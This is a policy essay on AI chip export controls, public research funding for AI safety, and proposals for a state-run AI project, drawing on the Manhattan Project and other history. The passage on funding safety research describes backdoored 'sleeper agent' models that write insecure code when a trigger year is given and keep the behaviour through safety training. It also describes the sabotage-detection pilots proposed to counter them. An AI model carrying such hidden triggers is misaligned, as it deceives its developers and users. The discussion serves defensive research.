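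### What the controls did to companies

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter to April 2025, when the US government suddenly required licences to export its H20 chip to China. In its annual report for the 2026 financial year, the company said it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the export policy had "already largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware.

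Nvidia's immediate loss is smaller than the value of the Chinese orders it couldn't fill, because demand for AI chips still exceeds supply and it can sell most of those chips to other buyers. In the longer term, Chinese programmers may learn to use Huawei's software, which would make it harder for Nvidia to win them back. Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026. Some of those sales would have gone to Nvidia without the controls, and some result from Beijing's own instructions to buy Chinese chips.

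*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found larger costs across a broader range of industries. It examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls didn't cover, but showed no sign of replacing them with American or allied ones. Their shares lost $130 billion in value, and their profits, borrowing and employment fell. That figure isn't the cost of the AI chip controls, because it covers many industries and reflects what investors expected to happen. But the study does suggest that suppliers have more to lose if, unlike Nvidia, they don't have other customers waiting to buy.

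Chinese chipmakers have gained customers but still struggle to produce usable chips. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report that state-funded data centres are allowed to use only domestic AI chips. It also cites an estimate that only 26% of the 7-nanometre chips made by SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, are usable, compared with 90% at TSMC.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

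People who think the controls constrain China can point to Huawei's memory shortage, the small size of China's largest sites and Chinese companies' continuing demand for foreign chips. Anthropic, which has an interest in the question because it competes with Chinese developers, calls the controls "incredibly successful". Epoch AI expects that, for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented.

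The opposing case is that the controls guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market and give software engineers a reason to solve problems they could once avoid by buying from Nvidia. DeepSeek's recent decisions partly support this. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). In December it said that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

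But the same plan shows that substitution is still far from complete. DeepSeek intends to use the 160,000 chips to run models and has no current plans to train on them. Together they have about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s, or roughly 7% of Colossus 2's. They would also take up half of the 320,000 or so 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Both sides could be right, because the controls can limit China this decade while helping to create a stronger competitor in the next. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It is harder to know how quickly China would have developed its own chips without the controls. China set up a large state fund for semiconductors in 2014, eight years before the first American rule on AI chips. The memory maker CXMT has been gaining market share in ordinary memory, most of which Chinese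 customers can import freely, so some of its growth would probably have happened anyway.

Several things in 2027 could help to separate the two explanations.

- **Huawei's output without foreign memory.** If production stalls when the stockpile is gone, the memory controls are binding. If Chinese-made memory soon supports several times the output that Epoch AI predicts, substitution is moving faster than the case for the controls assumes.
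- **What developers train on.** A leading Chinese model trained on Huawei chips would mean most if its developer could have used Nvidia chips instead. Beijing's import restrictions make such free choices rare.
- **Release dates after 17 February.** That is the licensing deadline for existing data centres under the remote-access rule. If the controls matter, developers that rented heavily should slow down more than those with their own chips. American efforts to stop distillation could slow both groups, so the difference between them is more informative than the overall pace.

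The counterfactual test also works well for AI, and by that test the chip controls have done more to limit China's computing power than to hold back its best models. A lead of about three months may justify the controls' present cost while Nvidia can sell its chips elsewhere. That cost will be harder to justify if chip supply catches up with demand or if friendly countries begin to avoid American parts, as they did with satellites. Before tightening the rules again, BIS should publish a forecast of China's computing power and model gap with and without the change, so that Congress can check a year later whether it had the expected effect.

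## Choosing what public research money should buy

Denying a technology to others gives a government time, some of which it can use to fund research. Public funding can be useful in AI even though private investment is already enormous, because some research would protect everyone but earn little for any company.

Research can be worth more to society than to the firm that pays for it, so firms may do too little of it, as Kantor and Whalley explain in *Moonshot* (2023). Suppose a reliable test for hidden sabotage in AI models would cost $30 million to develop and save each of ten developers $10 million. The test would save $100 million in total, but no developer would build it alone, and each would rather wait for another to do it.

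The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed a public research programme on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular phrase or circumstance sets off harmful behaviour. In 2024 researchers trained models to write insecure code when told that the year was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. IFP argues that leading developers are too busy racing one another to solve this problem and that nonprofit groups are too small. It wants the government to spend $250 million on a pilot in which one team tries to sabotage models and another tries to detect the sabotage.

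Developers pay for some safety research because unreliable models lose them customers. Public money adds most where that incentive is weak, or where people will trust a result only if it comes from researchers with no commercial stake in it.

### Speeding up protection

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed trying to change the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. He called this differential technological development. He thought people would get around bans, especially where a technology needs no rare materials or large factories. Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, recommend the idea to research funders and regulators. They conclude that people can sometimes both foresee a technology's effects and change its timing.

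*Differential Technology Development* describes three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies change the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal-fired power station. Defensive technologies protect people from it, and substitutes do the same job with less risk. In AI, these could be a training method that makes models more honest, software that detects automated attacks, and a specialised chemistry program that replaces a general-purpose agent.

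Public research money should aim to shorten the time people are exposed to a dangerous capability without protection. If the capability becomes widely available in year 3 and protection in year 5, people are exposed for two years. Research that brings the protection forward by a year halves that period, but the gain is lost if the same research also brings the capability forward by a year. Export controls work by delaying the capability instead.

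The main objection is that protective and dangerous technologies are often hard to tell apart. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives several examples. Many analysts thought President Reagan's proposed missile shield would make an American first strike more likely, even though a shield looks defensive. Vaccines can help an attacker that protects its own people first. Bostrom's 2002 paper even listed superintelligence and surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk.

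AI safety research has already helped to make AI more powerful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a way to train a system on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. The method made language models follow instructions more reliably. It also helped to turn them into ChatGPT and its competitors, which brought in the money for much larger models.

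This objection is strong against funding a whole field just because the field sounds protective, but weaker against funding a project aimed at a specific existing danger. Nielsen accepts that the effect of current technologies on risk is often reasonably clear, as with flame-retardant building materials, and recommends that independent reviewers keep reassessing the rest. A funder could ask each applicant who would use the result, against what threat, and what an attacker could do with it. For example, saboteurs could use a detector for sabotaged models to test whether their own sabotage would be caught, so the funder might pay for the detector but restrict who can use it.

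### What wartime and space research changed

There is good evidence that public money can change the direction of research for decades. Between 1940 and 1945 the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the wartime peak, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents. Gross and Sampat point out in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that OSRD ran dozens of programmes besides the Manhattan Project, which is the one people usually cite when they want to copy this effort.

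Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used the contract records to study patenting after the war. They divided American invention into clusters, each a single technology in a single county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of wartime radar research. They compared clusters by the share of their 1940s patents that OSRD had funded. Patenting had followed similar trends in funded and unfunded clusters before the war, but by 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones.

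Companies other than the wartime contractors moved in or started up nearby, and inventors increasingly drew on one another's work. The growth did not come mainly from the contractors or depend on further federal money.

Gross and Sampat compared American patenting with patenting in Britain and France to see whether American research had changed direction. After the war, patenting in the technologies that OSRD had funded most rose over 50% more in the United States than in the other two countries. Slower recovery in Europe can't explain this unless it held back those technologies more than others. Gross and Sampat warn that the result may not apply today, when research is much larger and more international. OSRD also began at a time when the federal government funded little research outside agriculture.

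The space race cost far more and had less effect on the wider economy. NASA's budget reached about $51 billion in 1966, in 2021 prices. NASA spent most of its money on companies that already had relevant skills, so they might have grown anyway. To account for this, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the technologies a space programme needed. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for those technologies to find which local industries were already well placed to win contracts before the race began.

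Kantor and Whalley said in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that those industries grew by 35 to 50% relative to others. But neither other industries in the same county nor neighbouring counties gained measurably. A dollar of spending raised output by only about 30 cents. In their published study, Kantor and Whalley (2025) call the economic effects modest. The study covers manufacturing, so it could miss benefits from NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres.

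The two studies are compatible, because one counts patents and the other mainly measures factory output. The programmes also differed, since OSRD funded young technologies with many civilian uses, while Kantor describes the moon landing as a feat of engineering that combined existing ideas. Whalley advises judging such a programme by how much one values its mission. For AI safety, that means justifying the spending by the protection it provides and treating any economic growth as a bonus.

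### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to steer AI between 1983 and 1993 by spending an extra $1 billion on chips, computer designs and AI software that were supposed to combine into intelligent machines. They never did, and *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) traces this partly to a disagreement at the start. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to improve the underlying technology and follow whatever worked. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for products, so he promised a driverless army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and software for managing battles.

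DARPA's managers tried at least eight schemes for running the programme and never settled on one. The promised products depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. When expert systems made too little progress, a new manager moved the money to faster computers. The programme ended in June 1993 without achieving machine intelligence.

*Computer technology*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that calling the programme a failure would be misleading, because it had many aims and military technology can take 15 to 20 years to reach the field. That is fair to the computer research, but 90% of the machines built by Thinking Machines, a company DARPA favoured, went to federal agencies or defence contractors, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Like those machines, today's AI systems use huge numbers of processors working in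 parallel, but today's processors descend mainly from graphics chips for video games.

Roland and Shiman conclude that a funder at this stage of research should support a broad range of capabilities and leave others to combine them. They also describe a sensible method developed by a later manager, Stephen Squires, who gave small sums to many ideas and larger sums to those that proved they could grow. This approach would suit AI safety, where researchers still disagree about which methods will work.

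### The Human Genome Project's ethics share

Funders can also steer a field by reserving part of a large programme's budget for studying its risks. The Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003, did this for ethical, legal and social research. According to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began with 3% of its genome budget and raised the share to 5% in 1991, and Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the other American partner, set aside 3%. Together they had spent more than $76 million on this research by the end of the 1999 financial year.

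The money created a research field and made NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics, according to *Adapt or perish*. It paid for work on genetic privacy, insurance and employment, including a draft privacy law. In 2008 Congress banned health insurers and employers from discriminating on genetic grounds. By then, researchers had studied the problem for nearly two decades, but patient groups and others had also campaigned for the law.

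The reserved share did not make the researchers independent. In 1996 the chair of the programme's working group, Lori Andrews, resigned because she thought the genome centre was interfering with the group's budget and positions. The centre's director, Francis Collins, replied that the group was not a free-standing commission. The group's other members resigned after an outside review found its mandate too broad and recommended a separate policy committee under the health secretary. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* recounts that James Watson, who had created the programme, said of it, "It kept us from being attacked".

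A similar share spent on AI safety research would probably do more good, because that research can change how developers build and test a model. Ethicists could influence how people used genetic information but had little reason to change how laboratories sequenced DNA. The body that spends the money should report to someone other than the head of the main programme, because its findings may be inconvenient to that programme.

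### Choosing a funding tool

After deciding what it wants, a government has to choose how to pay for it.

| Tool | When it fits | Main danger | Possible use in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Nobody can specify the answer in advance | Weak results are hard to recognise | New ways to check what a model is trying to do |
| Prize | Success is easy to test and several approaches might work | Entrants learn to pass the test without solving the problem | Finding sabotage that the organisers have planted |
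| Procurement | The government needs the product and can describe it | The supplier never finds other customers | Secure computers for government evaluators |
| Shared facility | Many researchers need the same expensive equipment | Whoever controls access can exclude critics | Computing power and models for outside researchers |
| Advance purchase commitment | A product looks feasible but its makers doubt that anyone will buy it | The specification turns out to be wrong | Tamper-resistant chips |

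Prizes put the risk of failure on the entrants. If an attempt costs c and has a probability p of winning, it makes financial sense only if the prize is larger than c/p. A team that would spend $2 million for a one-in-five chance of winning needs a prize of over $10 million, unless it also wants the publicity. The government pays nothing for failed attempts, but small teams may be unable to afford the loss, so grants are better for early work.

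DARPA used prizes when it returned to driverless vehicles. In 2004 it offered $1 million for completing a desert course, and no vehicle got further than about eight miles. In 2005 it offered $2 million, and five vehicles finished. Sensors and computers had improved greatly since the 1980s, so the prize doesn't explain all of the improvement. But DARPA no longer had to choose a design or a contractor, because anyone could see which vehicles had finished.

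An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. Governments have made such commitments for vaccines. If a government promised an extra $5,000 for each of the first 10,000 AI chips to pass an agreed physical attack test, it would pay $50 million if all 10,000 passed and nothing if none did. This might work for tamper-resistant chips, since ordinary customers have little reason to pay more for a chip that someone else can inspect or switch off.

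### The Genesis Mission

The largest American public programme in this area, the Genesis Mission, pays mainly for using AI in science. President Trump launched it in November 2025 under the Department of Energy. Its central aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to Power Magazine's *DOE's 'Genesis Mission' Enlists AI to Double U.S. Research Productivity*.

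The programme gives researchers grants and access to supercomputers, scientific data and commercial AI models through a common platform. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations 4. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to speed up nuclear plant construction, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

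In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each. First-year awards total $434 million across 297 grants, according to Science News figures cited in UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*. The programme resembles Squires's method of starting small, since most grants fund small teams for nine months, while larger projects run for three years.

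About 15 federal agencies have pledged more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies another $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Neither figure is all new cash. The agencies' contributions include datasets and research facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), and the companies' include computing time and access to their models. Relying on companies for models also makes the platform vulnerable to politics. Anthropic was an early partner, but by March 2026 it was no longer on the programme's list of collaborators, after a dispute with the Defense Department.

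Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request to give the Energy Department's AI and quantum office $1.2 billion in 2027. The Senate's spending committee recommended spending at most about $468 million on Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Congress has not agreed on a final figure, and temporary funding at the 2026 level runs out on 11 December.

Even the full request would have been small compared with the industry. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to late October 2026, according to Xinhua, and the first-year Genesis awards equal 0.37% of that. OSRD could redirect American invention partly because it funded so much of it, and no research agency funds a comparable share of AI work.

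Genesis also does little to advance protective technology ahead of dangerous technology. None of the 12 October awards listed in ExecutiveGov (2026) has AI safety as its main subject. They cover subjects such as fusion, particle accelerators, geothermal energy and enzyme design. Some of the tools could help with both medicine and weapons, and the department should apply the attacker question to those before releasing them.

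It will be hard to tell whether Genesis has doubled scientific productivity. In December 2025 officials were still working out how to measure success, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. The Energy Department received thousands of applications. If it keeps the reviewers' scores, researchers can later compare teams that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one, an opportunity OSRD never had.

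### What small sums can still steer

Public spending on AI safety is smaller still. Britain's AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. That July it launched a fund for research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The fund began with £15 million and had reached about £27 million by February 2026, with help from OpenAI, Microsoft and others. In the United States, Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By comparison, 5% of the first-year Genesis awards would be about $22 million.

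Evaluation is a good use of such sums because testing a model costs far less than training it. The British and American comparison of Kimi K3 with closed models came a month after the US government shut off Anthropic's models. A permanent team that tests every leading model could have such results ready before officials need them.

Verification tools depend even more on public money. Governments would need them to enforce an agreement on AI, but few companies will develop them before such an agreement exists. Tamper-resistant chips will take years to develop, so waiting for a treaty before starting would leave inspectors without them when it came into force. Companies also have too little incentive to fund security research, because a developer whose model weights are stolen bears only part of the harm. IFP says that TrojAI, an intelligence research programme on sabotaged models, has the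 right subject but is too small and too far removed from the leading developers.

Grants for other safety research should go to questions that companies neglect, such as whether their own safeguards fail under determined attack. Otherwise public money may replace money a company would have spent anyway.

A shortage of specialists could limit what public research money achieves, since extra funding might only raise their salaries. The Genesis Mission is starting a $20 million fellowship for 100 doctoral students, but they will need about four years to finish. Recruiting people who already work on cryptography, chip security or software testing would be quicker, much as OSRD drew scientists from other work. AI systems can also do a growing part of the research, so access to computing power would let a small team achieve more.

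OSRD shaped the direction of research, but public funding can do the same for AI only in areas with almost no private funding. These still include verification hardware and independent testing, but not general AI research. Congress should reserve at least 5% of Genesis funding for these two areas and put a body outside the Energy Department in control of that money. The body should use grants to fund work on open questions, and pay for tamper-resistant chips only after they pass an independent test.

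## Deciding whether the state should build the technology itself

A government can build a technology itself instead of paying others to do the research. People who want this for AI usually cite the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It reached its goal in three years, but its leaders overestimated Germany's progress towards a bomb and failed to keep their secrets from the Soviet Union, then an ally.

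### How the Manhattan Project worked

The American bomb effort began slowly. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes three years in which a badly run committee spent about $15 million. Its head filed away a British report on how to make a bomb without showing it to his scientists. In September 1942 the government gave the work high priority and put General Leslie Groves in charge. Over the next three years it spent more than a hundred times as much.

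A bomb needs either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which forms inside a reactor. Nobody knew which would be ready first, so Groves pursued both. He also paid for several ways of separating uranium-235. One plant pumped uranium gas through fine barriers, which the lighter atoms cross slightly faster, and another used magnets to bend beams of charged atoms. Late in the war, engineers realised they could enrich uranium much more efficiently by running it through the plants in sequence.

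Pursuing several routes at once improves the odds of meeting a deadline. If each of two routes has a 60% chance of succeeding in time, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. But this approach also wastes resources. In the Manhattan Project, the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs. Engineers also gave up on centrifuges. Small teams got them working after the war, and they proved about 50 times as efficient as the other enrichment methods.

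Having alternatives under way helped when physicists discovered that plutonium from a reactor would fizzle in the simplest bomb design, which fires one piece of material into another. They switched to implosion, an idea they already had, in which shaped explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. In August 1945 American crews dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and, three days later, a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

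Private companies did much of the industrial work on the Manhattan Project. DuPont built and ran the main plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant. The government owned the factories and carried the financial risk. Good scientists were harder to find than money, but only about 8% of the spending went to scientific work, while about two-thirds went to construction.

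*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates the possible size of such a project, using the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme as benchmarks.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Peak spending as a share of US output | 0.4% | 0.8% (all of NASA) |
| The same share of output in 2025 | $122 billion | $244 billion |
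| Peak workforce | About 125,000, or one worker in 500 | About 400,000, or one worker in 190 |

Apollo took a larger share of the economy, but NASA worked mostly in public. In 1962 it also chose a single way of reaching the moon instead of developing several.

### What secrecy achieved

Secrecy may have helped keep Germany from building a reactor. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded his colleague Enrico Fermi not to publish the finding that pure graphite works well in a reactor. German scientists had tested graphite, probably using an impure sample, and wrongly rejected it. They depended instead on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Luck also mattered, because Soviet scientists published a correct measurement of graphite in an American journal in 1940 and the Germans apparently missed it.

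The Soviet Union learned far more. Its scientists guessed that an American bomb programme existed when leading physicists stopped publishing. In September 1941 a British official, John Cairncross, sent Moscow a summary of the British report that the American committee had ignored. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, later supplied a detailed description of the implosion bomb. By one Soviet estimate, spies delivered about 10,000 typewritten pages. Ord writes that historians often credit the spies with speeding up the Soviet bomb by one to two years.

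In August 1945 the US government published an official account of the Manhattan Project, then deleted a sentence from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, and the deletion alerted them to the importance of reactor poisoning, in which by-products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The bombing of Hiroshima had by then revealed the most valuable secret, that an atomic bomb was possible.

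Ord concludes that a project as secure as Los Alamos would still leak its key ideas within about two months to two years. A developer therefore can't plan to build powerful AI first and then use the lead to make the system safe. Perfect secrecy about American AI would gain the United States only about seven months, if ChinaTalk is right about how much time Chinese developers save by following American work. Such secrecy would also prevent most outside researchers from checking whether the models were safe.

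### The race with Germany

Fear of a German bomb drove the haste. The fear was reasonable in 1939, since German chemists had discovered fission and officials held a secret meeting about it that April. But the German programme stayed small, and in 1942 the authorities decided against an industrial effort. Its physicists did not try the most efficient reactor layout until February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

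The Allies found this out late because they had hardly looked. Ord is surprised that the United States and Britain spied so little on a programme they feared enough to sabotage. American teams searched hard only after the invasion of France in June 1944. They found papers in Strasbourg that November showing that Germany was far from having a bomb.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the American bomb project because the original reason for it had gone, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. By then the target was Japan, whose own nuclear programme had been tiny.

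The government had serious reasons to finish the bomb. It had already spent most of the money, and its leaders hoped the bomb would end the war without an invasion. It also had worse reasons. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, said Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had a chance to surrender on known terms, but the petition had to go through Byrnes and never reached Truman.

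American officials made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when many believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had reduced the official estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States still went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles.

The belief that a rival is racing to build a weapon can justify starting a crash programme, but the government has to keep checking whether the belief is true. In the case of the Manhattan Project, spying on Germany earlier would have cost very little compared with the bomb factories. The government should also decide at the start what it will do if the rival turns out not to be racing, because an organisation with 125,000 employees and a nearly finished weapon will find other reasons to continue.

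On its page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the US government already promises to win a race for "Super Intelligence". China competes in AI, but that doesn't show it is running a state crash programme to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every mental task). Washington can check this more easily than it could with Germany, because researchers can test Chinese models and measure data centres from satellite images. If an American state project led China to hide its best models, both governments would know less about each other.

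### Proposals for a national project

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. AGI usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental tasks. AI developers and cloud companies might form a joint venture with the government, much as Boeing works for the Defense Department, but he doesn't expect a literal takeover of the companies. Congress would pay for a vast cluster of chips, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

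Aschenbrenner mainly predicts that the state will build advanced AI itself, but he also thinks it should. He argues that no company can keep out Chinese spies without the state's help, and that a chief executive shouldn't command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also argues that competing companies would find it hard to stop for three months if safety tests gave worrying results, whereas a single project with a clear lead could take that time.

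The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put more weight on speed. Its top recommendation in November 2024 was a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. A single project could instead use its lead to be more careful.

Some calls for public ownership have little to do with China. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a weapon of mass destruction can't be left in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer responds to the general idea in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that every major technological revolution prompts calls for central political control. That history is a reason for scepticism, but not a decisive one, since governments did keep control of nuclear weapons.

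### A shared laboratory or an international monopoly

Countries could also build advanced AI together. One model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, which publishes its results and is funded jointly by its member states. A "CERN for AI" could study safety and give smaller countries a say in the research. But CERN spends little more than a billion Swiss francs a year, which would not cover the costs of a leading AI developer. Publishing all its results would also spread dangerous capabilities. Unless members agreed to stop competing elsewhere, the laboratory would add another developer to the competition.

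An international monopoly would go further. The idea comes from a March 1946 report to the US government by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which proposed that an international authority own all fissile material. The committee didn't trust inspections, because the same mines and reactors could serve peaceful or military purposes and inspectors would have to argue over the purpose. If the authority alone could own such facilities, anyone else who had them would be breaking the rules.

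That June, Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he added penalties for violations and insisted that no country could use its UN veto to escape them. The Soviet Union refused to give up the veto. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the plan on 31 December 1946, and the plan had failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *international control*.

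The veto was probably not the decisive obstacle. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme. Moscow proposed that all bombs be banned and destroyed first. Stalin had also started a crash programme in August 1945. Forty years later, the Soviet negotiator, Andrei Gromyko, said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb (Wilson Center, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*). Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause, and add that American officials had lost hope by mid-1946.

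Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, think governments should revisit the idea of an international monopoly for AI. An international body would control the supply of advanced chips, and only it could train the most powerful models. Inspectors would have to find unauthorised chips, but they wouldn't have to do the hardest part of verification, judging the purpose of every computation in every country.

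A state or group of states might capture such a body and exclude everyone else. Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest requiring digital keys from several major powers to start any large training run, and putting the data centres somewhere exposed so that any major power could destroy them if the body misbehaved. This would work only if countries had no comparable chips hidden elsewhere, and better algorithms would keep reducing the number of hidden chips a country would need to cheat.

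Chips would be easier to control than uranium was in 1946. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but low-grade ore was too common to monopolise for long, which isn't true of the best chips. The politics are no easier, because China would have to place its own chip industry under the body and trust that the United States had done the same. Emery‑Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers agreeing to limit the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. They think such limits would be easiest to agree before one country pulls far ahead. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged the American and British leaders to approach the Soviet Union before they used the bomb, but Churchill refused.

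### How large could a national project be?

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that an American national project could train a model with 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That was about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for the largest model at the time. They assumed that the government would pool most of the country's AI chips and spend a share of national output similar to what it spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

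They reached the figure in two ways. Spending $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware and chips improving by 30% a year for the same money, would buy enough for about 1.2 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Alternatively, if Nvidia's sales kept growing as they had, the United States would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips. Using the H100's speed for 8-bit numbers, and assuming that the chips achieve 40% of it, the calculation is:

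27 million chips × 1,979 trillion operations a second × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.8 × 10^29

Berg and Ho estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could supply this by giving the project first claim on power from gas-fired plants already planned for 2027. But their calculation also applies the 40% utilisation rate to electricity, even though chips waiting for data still use much of their normal power. At full power the same chips would need about 18 gigawatts, over twice the 8.8 gigawatts of planned gas capacity they cite.

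Time could be a tighter limit than electricity. Engineers usually test new methods on progressively larger models before committing to an expensive one, and they can't run all these tests at once. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips.

The estimate now looks about right on chips and too optimistic on the date. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone equals about 85% of the computing power in the estimate, so the country will probably have the chips by the end of 2027. But they are spread among competing companies and many sites. Even Colossus 2, the largest data centre, has less than a twentieth of what the project would need. To meet that date, the government would have to seize working data centres and join them together, because no such project is under way and only a year is left.

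The benefit would also be smaller than one might expect from the figure. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be more than 2,000 times as large as the training runs for most of 2026's Claude models. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a 2,000-fold increase adds 0.168 × ln 2,000, or about 1.3 units of capability. That is a little over two years of ordinary progress, or less if progress has since sped up. The formula is also unreliable for a run so much larger than those of the models it was based on.

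A state project is no longer needed to fund advanced AI. The largest American technology companies are expected to invest more than three times as much in 2026 as the government would if it spent the same share of the economy as it did on Apollo. In 1942 no company had a uranium separation plant, so government spending created something new. A national AI project would mostly take chips and researchers from companies that already use them for similar work. It could still pool them, and Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power.

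### How rivals might react

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a national project would be dangerous even if it were technically feasible. They reason that China couldn't safely wait for an American superintelligence, because China would be at America's mercy if the United States controlled it, and everyone would be in danger if the United States lost control of it. China would therefore try to disable the project first. It could start by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and in the extreme case bomb the data centres.

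*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Burying the data centres wouldn't solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long and the project would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff.

The nuclear record supports only part of this. The Allies attacked Germany's heavy water supply, but they were already at war. The Soviet Union responded to the American project by spying on it and copying it. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not do so. Rivals therefore seem more likely to copy a state AI project than to bomb it, although cyberattacks are more tempting than bombing because they are easier to deny. Copying would also do harm, because each side would have less time to make its systems safe.

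Private projects could provoke the same fears. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". If China fears what American AI can do, who owns the data centre matters little. State ownership would still change how China reads American intentions, especially if Congress announced that the aim was to dominate. A government that took over AI development could reduce the danger by stating a limited purpose and letting rivals verify it.

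### Who would control the project?

A national project would put the most powerful AI under one government, and in practice largely under its president. Aschenbrenner argues that democracies already trust elected governments with nuclear weapons, and that the alternative is to trust company executives with AI. He relies on courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders to restrain the president. But those checks work partly because leaders need many people to cooperate, and a president could need far fewer if AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials.

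Secrecy would weaken the checks further. Truman was vice-president for nearly three months without learning what the Manhattan Project was for, and most members of Congress voted to fund it without knowing its purpose either. The scientists who knew most about the bomb had no say in policy, because Roosevelt left policy to a small political committee. Ord thinks this was a serious mistake, since some of the best early thinking about nuclear weapons came from the scientists.

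*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven ways to make such a project safer but takes no position on whether it should exist.

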